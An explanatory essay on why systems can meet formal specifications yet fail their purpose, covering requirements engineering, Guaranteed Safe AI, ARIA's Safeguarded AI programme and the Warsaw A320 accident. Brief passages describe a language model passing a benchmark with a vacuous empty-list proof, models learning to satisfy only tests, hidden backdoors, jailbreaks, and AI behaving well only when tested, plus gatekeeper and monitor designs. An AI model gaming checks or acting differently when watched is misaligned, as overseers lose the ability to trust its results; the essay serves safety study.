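# When a system meets its specification but fails its purpose, and when abstractions hide what matters

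## What it means to meet a specification and miss its purpose

A formal specification is a precise statement, usually in mathematical notation, of what a system must do. Engineers write one so that they can check the system against it. In formal verification, the most demanding kind of check, they prove that a model of the system satisfies the specification for every possible input, and a computer program normally checks the proof. Because the proof establishes only agreement with the specification, a system can satisfy its specification completely and still not do what the people who ordered it wanted, such as bring a lift to the right floor.

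A second problem is that every description engineers use to reason about a system omits some detail. A description that predicts the system perfectly for one question can omit the fact needed to answer another. The two problems are connected because a specification uses the terms of some description and cannot constrain anything those terms can't express.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

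Suppose the specification for a program that sorts a list of numbers requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns the empty list meets this specification, because the empty list has no pair of elements that could be out of order. The University of Washington's *Another classic mis-specification*, a slide from a programming course, gives another example, a loop that writes 1 into the first position, 2 into the second and so on. Its output is in order and has the right length, but the loop has overwritten the user's data.

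A condition on the output, like this one, is a postcondition. A precondition is what the program may assume about its input. In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, combined the two in a single claim: if the precondition holds when the program starts, the postcondition holds when it finishes. The claim does not cover inputs that violate the precondition, and it does not guarantee that the program finishes. Preconditions are often modest. In Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine-checked proof, the helper function that inserts a number into a list assumes that the list is already sorted. But a proof of correctness can depend entirely on the precondition. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of how well language models write specifications, describes a problem about rectangles in which all but at most one are guaranteed to share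 a common point. Two models left out this guarantee, and without it no program's answer could be proved correct.

The usual fix for sorting is to add a postcondition that the output be a permutation of the input, meaning that it contains the same elements, each occurring the same number of times. Both the textbook chapter and *Loop invariants* (2012) specify sorting this way. The empty list now passes only when the input was empty. As the Washington slide points out, this specification still does not require elements with equal keys to stay in their original order. That order may matter a good deal to someone sorting the day's orders by customer, though someone sorting plain numbers cannot tell the difference.

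One description refines another when it adds detail and allows no behaviour that the other rules out. "Ordered permutation" refines "ordered", and the insertion sort program refines "ordered permutation". Refinement lets engineers move from a specification to running code while keeping what they have proved. But it preserves only what the specification states, so the empty-list program is a valid refinement of "ordered".

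The textbook chapter has readers prove insertion sort correct in Coq, a proof assistant, which accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. The proof has two parts. First, the reader shows that inserting a number into a sorted list leaves it sorted, then uses induction, starting from the empty list, to show that the final output is sorted. Second, the reader shows that the output is a permutation of the input, because insertion neither loses nor duplicates an element. The proof covers every possible input, whereas testing could only sample them. Coq would also accept a proof that the program that always returns the empty list produces sorted output. That proof takes one step, because the first clause of the chapter's definition of "sorted" is that the empty list is sorted.

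Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models formal specifications and had them write both the program and the proof. One specification, in the proof language Lean, was supposed to describe sorting a list and removing its duplicates. A model wrote a program that returns the empty list, with a proof that Lean accepted. The specification's faulty condition was that a number *x* is in the result exactly when *x* is in the input and occurs once in the result. The empty list satisfies this condition because both sides are false for every *x*. Any sorted selection from the input without repeats would also have passed. The requirement that each number in the result occur only once should have been a separate condition.

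Bursuc and colleagues found other faulty specifications when they inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand. They judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poor translations of their originals. These rates are rough because the sample had only five solutions for each language and source.

A vacuous proof is valid but establishes little or nothing. Sometimes the author knows how little it establishes. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) presents a machine-checked theorem about a routine that reorders one array to follow another. The theorem's postcondition is "True", so it guarantees that the routine returns a result without an error for all inputs up to a certain length, but it doesn't constrain what the result contains. That guarantee is useful, provided nobody reads "verified sorting routine" and assumes the result was also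 proved correct.

### World, requirement, specification, program and machine

Sorting is an easy case because the list and the result are both inside the computer. Most systems serve a purpose outside it. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, distinguishes two kinds of failure on this basis. In one, a programmer makes a mistake. In the other, the hardware works correctly and the software satisfies its specification, but the results may still be disastrous because someone misjudged the environment the software would run in.

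Jackson had worked on the problem with Pamela Zave since the early 1990s, and by Zave's account the 2000 paper with Carl and Elsa Gunter condensed that work. In it Gunter, Gunter and colleagues (2000), in *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications*, distinguish five descriptions:

- W, the world: the domain assumptions, or what engineers take to be true of the surroundings whatever the system does.
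- R, the requirement: the condition in the world that people want.
- S, the specification: what the system must do, in terms it can observe and control.
- P, the program.
- M, the machine: the platform that runs the program, including its sensors and actuators.

One example is a patient monitor. The requirement is that a nurse receive a warning if the patient's heartbeat stops. The machine has only a sensor that picks up sound from the patient's chest and a buzzer at the nurses' station, so it has no access to the heartbeat itself. Each description may mention only some of these things.

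| Kind of phenomenon | In the monitor | Descriptions that may mention it |
|---|---|---|
| In the world, hidden from the machine | the heartbeat, the nurse | W, R |
| In the world, visible to the machine | sound at the chest | W, R, S, P, M |
| In the machine, visible to the world | the buzzer | W, R, S, P, M |
| In the machine, hidden from the world | sensor readings in memory | P, M |

S has the narrowest vocabulary of the five. It may mention only what the machine and the world share, here the sound and the buzzer, so it cannot contain the words "heartbeat" or "nurse". A suitable S might be: if the sound stays below a certain threshold for five seconds, the buzzer sounds within one second. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

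How can a statement about sound and buzzers secure a result about hearts and nurses? The link is adequacy, the property that the world and the specification together guarantee the requirement:

W ∧ S ⇒ R

For the monitor, W must include two facts: a chest whose heart has stopped stays quieter than the threshold, and a nurse is always close enough to hear the buzzer. If the heart stops, the chest goes quiet by the first fact, the buzzer sounds by S, and a nurse hears it by the second fact. The conclusion depends on all three premises. Jackson insists that it follow from W and S alone, so if the argument also depends on a fact that everyone on the ward knows but nobody wrote down, nobody has yet shown adequacy.

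The programmers must separately show that M ∧ P ⇒ S, meaning that the program, on this machine, does what the specification requires. Together, the two obligations give W ∧ M ∧ P ⇒ R, which is what the hospital is paying for. Program verification usually establishes only the programmers' part. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) applies the same division to AI agents. In its example of a lift, sending the control signal is part of the specification, and the lift arriving safely at the right floor is the requirement.

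An implication is true whenever its left side is false, so if W and S contradict each other, W ∧ S ⇒ R holds for any R, and a specification that no behaviour could satisfy is adequate for every purpose. The model therefore also needs a consistency condition that covers every pattern of sound W allows. For each pattern, S must permit the machine at least one response, and W must not rule out any response that S permits. Suppose the ward cuts power to its buzzers between midnight and six, and W records this. W and S are then compatible on any night when the patient stays well, but they contradict each other if the heart stops during those hours. Adequacy still formally holds, because W and S together make that case logically impossible, but the ward fails the consistency condition because W rules out the response that S requires.

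### Abstraction, and what a sensor throws away

An abstraction is a map α from detailed states to coarser ones. If α(*c*₁) = α(*c*₂), then the detailed states *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the same state in the coarse description, so no statement in the coarse vocabulary can be true of one and false of the other.

The monitor's sensor is such a map. A full state of the ward includes the heartbeat, the sound at the chest and the nurse's whereabouts, and the sensor keeps only the sound. Suppose W allows two courses of events that have the same sound throughout, whatever the buzzer does, but the heart stops in only one of them. S permits the same buzzer behaviour in both, since S can refer only to sound and buzzer. If the hospital wants a warning when the heart stops and silence when it goes on beating, no consistent specification is adequate, and better programming does not help. The monitor can respond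 to a stopped heart only because W ties the heartbeat to the sound and so excludes such pairs.

In Jackson's lift example, such ties let the controller stop a rising car near a floor without measuring its position between floors. The controller can switch the motor and read a sensor at each floor that comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below. According to W, a rising car coasts a further 8 inches after the motor stops. The controller therefore cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on, and the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. The customer would also like the lift to cancel a passenger's request if the passenger gets out early, but no controller can do this in an ordinary lift. Buttons and floor sensors do not identify individuals, so the controller cannot always tell whether the passenger has left. Only new equipment would help, and Jackson calls adding it engineering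 the environment, as opposed to developing software.

Abstraction is still useful, because different purposes call for different classifications of the same events. He illustrates this with a telephone. Lifting the handset and pressing the speaker button are different events, but if the phone was ringing, they are the same to someone who wants to know whether the call was answered. His warehouse example shows the risk of abstraction. If a system records only deliveries and withdrawals of stock, their running total gives the amount that should be on the shelves. The actual amount may differ, because the system doesn't record theft.

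### Four ways to fail

The argument for the monitor relied on premises about the world, the specification and the machine, all stated in a limited vocabulary. A flaw in any of these can put the patient at risk even if the others are sound.

**The specification is too weak.** The S given above requires the buzzer to sound when the chest is quiet but does not require silence otherwise, so a buzzer that never stops satisfies it. That buzzer even satisfies the one-sentence requirement, since a nurse does receive a warning whenever a heart stops. She also receives one at every other moment, which no hospital wants. The specification lacks an "only if", an omission that experts also miss. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that the language model GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements that two arrays have in common. It required everything in the result to appear in both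 arrays, without repeats, but did not require the common elements to appear in the result, so the empty list satisfies it. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong", and an automated check found the gap they had missed. When an optimisation process, such as the training of an AI agent, exploits a gap of this kind, researchers call the outcome specification gaming.

**The world is not as W describes it.** Suppose the patient is on a ventilator whose noise is softer than a heartbeat but still above the threshold. If the heart stops, the chest does not go quiet, and the buzzer stays silent, as S permits. The program has no bug, and the proof that it meets S is correct. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) applies the same reasoning to machine learning systems, and adds that an assumption that was true at the start can become false as conditions change. Sometimes the system itself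 causes the change. Nurses who trust a buzzer, for example, may well spend less time within earshot of it. Jackson therefore wants W to describe the surroundings as they will be once the machine is in use, but concedes that human habits are notoriously hard to predict.

**The real machine departs from M.** Suppose M includes the statement that a certain memory location always holds the current sound level. Then the sensor freezes and keeps delivering its last reading, taken while the heart was beating. The theorem M ∧ P ⇒ S still holds, but it no longer applies to the device beside the bed, because M is false of it. The essay *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* makes the general point that a proof about a program has to assume that the hardware executes it correctly, and a stray cosmic ray can flip a bit. The boundary between W and M depends partly on standpoint. An operating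 system developer treats the processor as part of the machine, while a programmer who writes for that system may take both the processor and the operating system as given.

**The vocabulary lacks a needed distinction.** Even if S is tightened so that the buzzer sounds only when the chest is quiet, a sensor that slips off the patient's skin will pick up nothing and set off the buzzer while the heart is still beating. S describes only sound levels, and the sensor reads the same level for a stopped heart as it does when it is loose, so no rewriting of S in those terms can separate the two. The remedy is a second sensor that detects contact with the skin. In other cases the machine could have registered the difference, but nobody thought to specify it. The same essay gives the example of encryption software with a proof that every output is correct. An attacker can still recover the secret key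 by timing the software, because the specification covered only outputs.

A false assumption and a missing distinction can be hard to tell apart afterward. The best test is to correct W and look for a new S that works. If the ventilator is quiet, there is one, since a higher threshold still separates its noise from a heartbeat. If the ventilator is as loud as a heart, there is none, because the two cases now produce the same reading. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant can be classified either way. A control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. Jackson recounts that the indicator showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve, not the valve's position. One can blame the false belief that the valve always follows the current. Jackson blames the lack of an explicit definition of "shut", which made it easy to substitute the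 current for the position. Correcting the belief alone would have given the operators reason to distrust the indicator, but they still would have needed an instrument that measured the valve's position.

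## The case for writing a specification and proving it

Defenders of formal specification accept that a system can meet its specification and still fail its purpose. They argue that a written specification lets people distinguish errors in the program from errors in what was requested, and that mathematical proof can then rule out errors in the program.

### Dijkstra's firewall

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave this view its best-known form. *In reply to comments*, his answer to critics of a talk on teaching computing, calls a specification a "logical firewall" between two concerns. The "pleasantness problem" is whether a system that meets the specification is the one people would like to have. The "correctness problem" is how to get a system that meets it.

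Dijkstra had argued for this division in an earlier essay, *A position paper on Software Reliability*. People can learn to use a hammer by using it, because a slightly different swing has a slightly different effect and there are only so many ways to swing. With a program, changing one character of the input can change the whole output, and there are so many possible inputs that experience with some is a poor guide to the rest. Dijkstra concluded that a program is more like a mathematical theorem, which people can use safely only if they know exactly what it assumes and what follows. A program's users get that knowledge from its specification.

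Dividing the work this way lets the user rely on the program without knowing how it works, and lets the programmer write it without knowing where people will use it. The programmer is to blame if the program breaks its specification, but not if it meets a clear specification and turns out to be the wrong tool. The division also isolates a question that mathematics can settle, because whether a program returns an ordered permutation does not depend on what the numbers stand for.

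The user's question depends on the system's surroundings, which Dijkstra thought were nearly always too vague to treat scientifically. He declined to say whether this question or correctness was more important, but he thought scientists should work on correctness, where they can contribute more than other people.

In the notation of the previous section, correctness is M ∧ P ⇒ S, and Dijkstra left everything else to the user. But once engineers write down W and R, they can also try to prove W ∧ S ⇒ R. Whether W is true and whether R is what people want remain informal questions. Researchers who want guarantees about AI propose to extend proof beyond the specification in this way.

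### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches to AI safety built on proof. The 17 authors include the machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and specialists in formal verification. They want the developers of sufficiently risky AI to carry the burden of showing that it is safe, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants already do. The evidence would have three components:

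- A world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification, which states in the terms of that model which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier, which produces a guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the model.

The world model serves as the domain assumptions W, linking the system's outputs to injuries and other harms. It can leave out much, but it must cover every effect relevant to the specification. Where exact prediction is impossible, it should include too many possible outcomes rather than too few.

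The word "specification" has a different meaning here. A safety specification can refer to anything in the world model, including people and injuries, so it corresponds to the requirement R, limited to harms. The verifier is therefore meant to cover the whole chain, W ∧ M ∧ P ⇒ R, not only the programmers' part.

Guarantees come in several strengths. The most straightforward is a proof that the system satisfies the specification for all inputs, relative to the model. If that isn't possible, the verifier may prove an upper limit on the probability of a violation. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate of such a limit, as long as the estimate converges as the verifier does more computation.

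They grade world models and specifications by how much safety each kind would give if it worked, not by how hard it would be to build.

| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the code | None |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A pool of human judges |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI system that nobody can inspect |
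| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Logical formulas in which neural networks recognise some human concepts |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules assembled from AI-written parts, all audited by people |
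| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties that take great effort to formalise |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context |

Neither level 0 nor level 5 has a world model. At level 0, nobody has written down the assumptions the system depends on, and at level 5 the guarantee needs no assumptions about the surroundings. A proof that a program sorts correctly is close to level 5, since the output is in order whatever happens outside the computer.

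Engineers can model a system's equipment rigorously and the people around it more loosely. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest that the model allow a set of possible behaviours, and that the verifier check the specification against every one.

### A tank that must not overflow

Suppose a factory lets a neural network control the pump that fills a 1,000-litre tank of solvent. (The example is invented.)

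**World model.** Each minute the network chooses an amount *u* to pump into the tank, and workers draw off an amount *d*. If the tank held *x* litres at the start of the minute, it holds *x* + *u* − *d* at the end. The only constraint on *d* is that it is never negative, because the engineers do not try to predict how much the workers will draw. The model also assumes that the gauge is accurate and that the pump delivers *u*.

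**Safety specification.** The tank never holds more than 1,000 litres.

**Verifier.** Nobody understands the network well enough to prove anything useful about it, so the engineers put a short program between the network and the pump. If *x* + *u* is at most 1,000, the program passes the order on. Otherwise it blocks the order and nothing is pumped. Suppose a minute starts with at most 1,000 litres in the tank. If the program passes the order, *x* + *u* is at most 1,000. If it blocks the order, *u* is zero and the level cannot rise. Withdrawals only lower the level, so the minute also ends with at most 1,000 litres. By induction, a tank that starts at a safe level stays safe.

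This proof covers every ordering the network could produce and every pattern of withdrawals. Dalrymple and colleagues do not require the AI system itself to be understandable, as long as the verifier can establish that the system or its output is safe.

The engineers can also quantify their doubts about the model. Suppose that in any given minute, if the model has held so far, the chance that it fails, for example because a gauge sticks or solvent flows back up a pipe, is at most ε. The probability that the tank stays within its limit for *n* minutes is then at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, a formula that Dalrymple and colleagues give for the general case. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee is about 99.86% for a day but only 59% for a year. These figures are minimums, since most failures of the model would not make the tank overflow. Still, to guarantee 99% for a year, the engineers would need ε to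 be about one in 52 million, and they would have to establish that from experience with gauges and pipes, not from the proof. Critics have this dependence in mind when they object that such a proof covers a model and not the world.

### Why proponents think testing cannot replace proof

Dijkstra's comparison with the hammer gives one reason not to rely on tests. A statistical argument can answer that objection, but it requires a lot of testing. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening. They conclude that its failure rate under the same conditions is probably below one per million miles. This is uncertain because a car with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of completing the million miles without a failure. For 95% confidence, engineers would need about three million miles without a failure, and showing that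 the rate is ten times lower would take ten times as many miles. The conditions may also change. For example, other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

Tests are even weaker against an opponent. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated in detail for several months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Someone with access to a model's training can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, that is cryptographically hard to detect. An AI system that could recognise a test might behave well only during the test. A proof that covers all inputs avoids these problems, at least within its model of the system, because it does not depend on which inputs anyone thought to try.

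Dalrymple and colleagues would keep testing and accept empirical evidence as part of a case for safety. Their historical example is bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for theory but weaker evidence for formal proof, because bridge engineers calculate loads and add safety margins without using a machine to check a theorem about the finished bridge.

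Proofs also rest on assumptions. Proponents claim that a world model makes these assumptions explicit, so experts can audit them beforehand and instruments can detect violations while the system runs.

### Specifying harms instead of everything people want

The proposal does not depend on a complete account of human wishes, which would be the most ambitious kind of specification. The engineers who wrote the tank's specification did not have to work out what the solvent was for, how much of it the workers needed or what it was worth. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers routinely write limited specifications like this, such as requiring a robot to avoid collisions or a drone to stay within a safe region. For an AI system doing medical research, they suggest limiting how dangerous the molecules it identifies may be.

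A system can also satisfy a limit completely. Once it keeps the tank below 1,000 litres, it cannot improve its score. If a reward can keep growing, the system always has more to gain and so has a reason to look for loopholes. Dalrymple and colleagues exclude unlimited rewards from safety specifications so that the pressure to optimise can stop.

One of their co-authors, Nora Ammann, now directs the Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis, gives another way to keep a specification modest, which is to limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to its probability if the system had done nothing. Whoever writes such a specification must define the harm and the comparison, but need not describe a good world.

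The drawback is that a pump that never runs also satisfies the tank's specification. Proponents can leave usefulness to ordinary training and testing, because factory staff will soon notice an empty tank. This works when an idle system is safe, but it would not work for the previous section's patient monitor, where the harm comes from a buzzer that stays silent.

Some harms are also hard to define. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot itself believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge these problems and add that an easily measured proxy for harm may fail once a capable system optimises against it, so a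 specification may have to be very accurate. The argument from harms is therefore much stronger for a pump or a drone than for a general assistant.

### Systems designed for proof, and proofs written by AI

Programmers wrote most existing software with no thought of proving it correct, and proving an arbitrary finished program correct may be hopelessly difficult. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, therefore argue that developers should build powerful AI from the start so that it provably satisfies human requirements. They call this the only path that guarantees safe and controlled artificial general intelligence. Their main reason is that no system, however intelligent, can do what is mathematically impossible. Unlike a theorem, a safeguard that depends on outwitting an AI system gets weaker as the system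 improves.

For neural networks, they propose letting training discover a method, extracting it with tools for interpreting networks, and rewriting it as ordinary code that comes with a proof. The world model would ultimately rest on physics, with approximate models of larger things built from models of smaller ones. Both proposals are far more ambitious than the tank example, where the engineers left the network as it was and proved a property of the short program around it. Ammann describes a more general version of that less demanding design, in which a monitor watches the main controller, a backup controller stands ready, and the proof covers the combination.

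Even when a system is designed for proof, someone has to find the proof, and until recently that took experts years. AI has strengthened the case most at this step. A proof is usually much harder to find than to check. In the tank example, the proof followed once the engineers saw that a safe minute leads to another safe minute. Finding the corresponding insight for a power grid might require an enormous search, but a small program could still check the resulting proof. People can therefore give the search to an AI system they do not trust, because the checker will reject a faulty proof.

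The search is quickly becoming easier. In the 2025 benchmark in which one model passed with an empty list, Bursuc and colleagues found that off-the-shelf language models produced a program with an accepted proof for 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the company's model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

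Some of the new work also uses specifications that are easy to state. ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes a Lean rewrite of the compression library zlib, with a proof that decompression recovers the original data. A program that left the data uncompressed would also satisfy that property alone. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* reports that the company Harmonic used its AI agent to prove that a faster version of an arithmetic library is equivalent to the original. The old program serves as the specification, which saves writing one but carries over any mistakes in the old program.

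Proofs that are easy to produce matter especially for computer security. ARIA argued in a May 2026 call for proposals that attackers have a structural advantage, because a defender must secure every entry point while an attacker needs only one workable chain of weaknesses. AI is making such chains easier to find. Fixing faults one at a time doesn't remove the advantage, but a proof can rule out a whole class of faults.

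Proofs can also help in training AI models. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple observed that a model rewarded for passing tests can learn to satisfy only the tests. He argued that a proof checker is much harder to cheat because the model must prove its code correct for all cases. The empty-list program shows the limit of this argument, since its proof covered all cases of a faulty specification. Ammann draws a similar conclusion about the whole approach. As AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people will have to examine them.

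### ARIA's programme in late 2026

Safeguarded AI, which began in 2024 under Dalrymple, was the most direct attempt to put this case into practice. According to Ammann, the original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Success would help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a framework that verifies what the AI does.

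ARIA has since given up much of that plan. In November 2025 it stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme and moved the £18 million to software tools. Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, so he now expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without ARIA's help. ARIA later cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. One reason, according to the programme's main page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, is that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

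As of early December 2026, the programme has a budget of £59 million and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Ammann has succeeded Dalrymple, who remains as technical adviser. Half of the work is an open-source toolkit that lets AI agents write models, specifications and proofs, and lets people audit them. The other half is applications. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can help prove properties of production software and hardware. Their targets range from code on millions of Android devices to systems for containing AI agents. Under the older plan, a team from the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply-chain workers and modelled what they do. Much of that work addressed Dijkstra's pleasantness problem, and it required people who knew the trade.

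ARIA made the change because of the speed of AI progress and the state of politics. No proof failed, so the change is only weak evidence against Guaranteed Safe AI, but the programme will not test the boldest part of the proposal, a gatekeeper for powerful general-purpose AI. Cybersecurity is an easier case, because much of what matters happens inside the computer and the world model can be comparatively small. ARIA also has a rolling call for machine-checked proofs under a stated threat model, which describes what an attacker can do and so serves as W. A central red team will attack the resulting systems, and it can break a correctly proved one only by finding something that the threat model or the specification left out.

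## The objection that a proof covers a model and not the world

Every guarantee in the previous section depends on a description of the world, and people have argued since the 1970s about how useful proofs that rely on one are. Three well-known attacks on program verification appeared between 1979 and 1988, and Michael Jackson later added a fourth, against Dijkstra's firewall. They concern different steps between a program and its purpose, so answering one may not answer the others.

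### Proofs that nobody reads

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem as colleagues read its proof, explain it to one another, simplify it and use the theorem in other work, since an error would probably surface along the way. A written proof alone does not convince them. Proofs about programs don't go through this process, because they are so long and tedious that nobody wants to read them. The three imagined a programmer who gives a program to an automatic verifier and gets back thousands of lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED". They doubted that this should give the programmer much confidence. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, still blames their paper for setting computer science back by decades.

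The argument about readers has not held up well, because a proof assistant checks every step and nobody has to follow the proof. People still have to trust the checker, but thousands of proofs can rely on the same one, so its users give it the kind of scrutiny that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis wanted for each proof. The three also doubted that proofs would ever extend from textbook algorithms to real software. Claude's proofs about 123 open-source libraries are evidence against that, although they cover only security properties.

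Another of their points has held up better. What people want from a program is informal and the program is formal, so the step from one to the other cannot itself be a formal proof. In Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark, a program that returned the empty list passed the checker because the specification was faulty. People still need to read specifications, even though they no longer need to read proofs.

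### A moonrise and a physical machine

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, opened his 1985 critique by describing a false alarm. In October 1960, an American early-warning radar in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack. The radar had detected the rising moon, which nobody had thought about when designing the system.

Smith argued that people build a computer system around a model, which picks out some features of a situation and ignores the rest. A proof of correctness shows only that two descriptions, the program and a specification written in the terms of that model, are consistent with each other. No comparable theory relates the model to the world, so Smith thought the word "correct" was too strong. The gap matters because a computer uses the model to decide what to do but acts on the world itself. A drug pump, for example, may calculate a dose from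 a few numbers, but the drug affects the whole patient, who may have an allergy that nobody recorded.

Proponents can reply that engineers should also prove W ∧ S ⇒ R, meaning that the assumptions about the world (W) and the specification (S) together imply the requirements (R). That is worth doing, but it still only relates descriptions to one another. If W had stated that the moon rises and reflects radar, an attempted proof would have exposed the fault. W left out the moon, and the engineers could not have discovered that omission by proving a theorem.

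Smith's argument still holds despite this reply, but it doesn't show that proofs are worth little. Engineers connect models to the world by measurement, and some measurements are extremely good. Once somebody thinks to include the moon in a model, predicting when it will rise is much easier than predicting how a human body will respond to a new virus. Smith's argument applies equally to both cases, so nobody can use it to judge how far to trust a particular model.

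In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer made a similar argument about the machine. Arithmetic proves that two plus two is four, but two litres of water mixed with two litres of alcohol make less than four litres, and we can only learn that by measuring. Similarly, a proof from the axioms of a programming language gives certainty about an algorithm on the ideal machine those axioms describe. But a running program causes physical events, and the proof shows only that the result follows if the hardware behaves as the axioms require.

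Ten computer scientists protested in a joint letter that Fetzer was attacking a view nobody in the field held. If so, they agreed with him about the logic and disagreed only about whether the word "verified" misleads customers. In practice, Fetzer's condition is usually the safer one to rely on. Millions of copies of a processor run all kinds of programs, so a design fault has many chances to show up, whereas the assumptions about one hospital ward get much less testing.

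### Whether a specification can keep the world out

Jackson, in *Engineering and Software Engineering*, quotes Dijkstra's description of the firewall and rejects it. He argues that even a purely mathematical task breaches it. A programmer asked to print the first thousand prime numbers has to know what a prime is, and the specification relies on that knowledge without stating it. Dijkstra could easily accept this, because his firewall separated two questions rather than two bodies of knowledge. The programmer needs to know about primes to get the program right, but doesn't need to know why anyone wants the list.

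Jackson's argument about systems that control equipment is harder to answer. Parts of the software affect one another through the equipment as well as inside the computer. Suppose one program heats a room whenever it is below 21°C, and another opens the windows whenever it is above 20°C. Each program meets its specification, but on a winter day the windows keep opening and the heating never switches off. Neither program refers to the other, but the air in the room connects them. Jackson compares such parts of the world to variables that several programs share. He concludes that an intelligible formal specification cleanly separating the software from its surroundings is "simply impossible".

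That goes further than his own earlier work supports. In his lift example, the controller must cut the motor as soon as a floor sensor comes on. Anyone can check a program against that rule without knowing any physics. But nobody could have written the rule, or judged it, without knowing that the car coasts another 8 inches. The firewall therefore works only for checking a program, not for designing one.

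Jackson also disagrees with Dijkstra about responsibility, holding that engineers must answer for how a system behaves in its actual surroundings and can't excuse a failure by citing an assumption. Early pendulum clocks, for example, ran faster in winter and slower in summer. Their makers could not restrict the clocks to one season, so they invented a pendulum that compensates for temperature.

### The Warsaw landing

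On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm and ran off the end of the runway. It hit an earth bank and caught fire, and a pilot and a passenger died. The plane's computer had blocked the main braking devices for nine seconds after the first wheels touched the ground.

The lock had a good purpose. Spoilers are panels that destroy the lift from the wings, and thrust reversers redirect the engines' exhaust forwards. Either could be disastrous in flight, so the system released them only when its sensors indicated a landing, and the crew could not override it. The Polish investigators gave these conditions:

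| Device | Condition for use on landing | Delay after first touchdown |
|---|---|---|
| Spoilers | shock absorbers compressed on both main legs, or wheels on both turning faster than 72 knots | 9 seconds |
| Thrust reversers | shock absorbers compressed on both main legs | 9 seconds |
| Wheel brakes | wheels on both main legs turning at 80% or more of a calculated reference speed | about 13 seconds |

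*An Example of Why-Because Analysis*, a textbook chapter on finding the causes of accidents, gives the same delays. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, gives slightly different conditions, in which one main leg on the ground was enough if its wheels were turning at 72 knots, and this also released the reversers. The difference does not affect what happened, because the wheels never reached the required speed during the delay.

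The spoilers show how the failure fits W ∧ S ⇒ R. Let four letters stand for four statements about the aircraft during landing, once the pilots have selected the spoilers:

- G: the aircraft is on the runway.
- C: both shock absorbers are compressed.
- V: the wheels on both sides are turning faster than 72 knots.
- D: the spoilers deploy.

The requirement R is G ⇔ D, since the spoilers should deploy on the ground and stay retracted in flight. The specification S is D ⇔ (C ∨ V). For S to guarantee R, the domain assumption W has to be G ⇔ (C ∨ V). Under W, the aircraft is on the runway exactly when at least one of the two signals is present. Under S, the spoilers deploy under the same condition, so they deploy exactly when the aircraft is on the runway.

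At Warsaw, G was true while C and V were both false. The spoilers stayed in, as S required, and R failed. The implication W ∧ S ⇒ R is still valid, so W must have been false, specifically its assumption G ⇒ (C ∨ V), that an aircraft on the runway always gives at least one signal. No proof failed, because aviation standards at the time did not require mathematical verification of such software, as Ladkin (1995) notes in *Analysis of a Technical Description of the Airbus A320 Braking System*. But a proof that the program met S would have succeeded without changing the landing.

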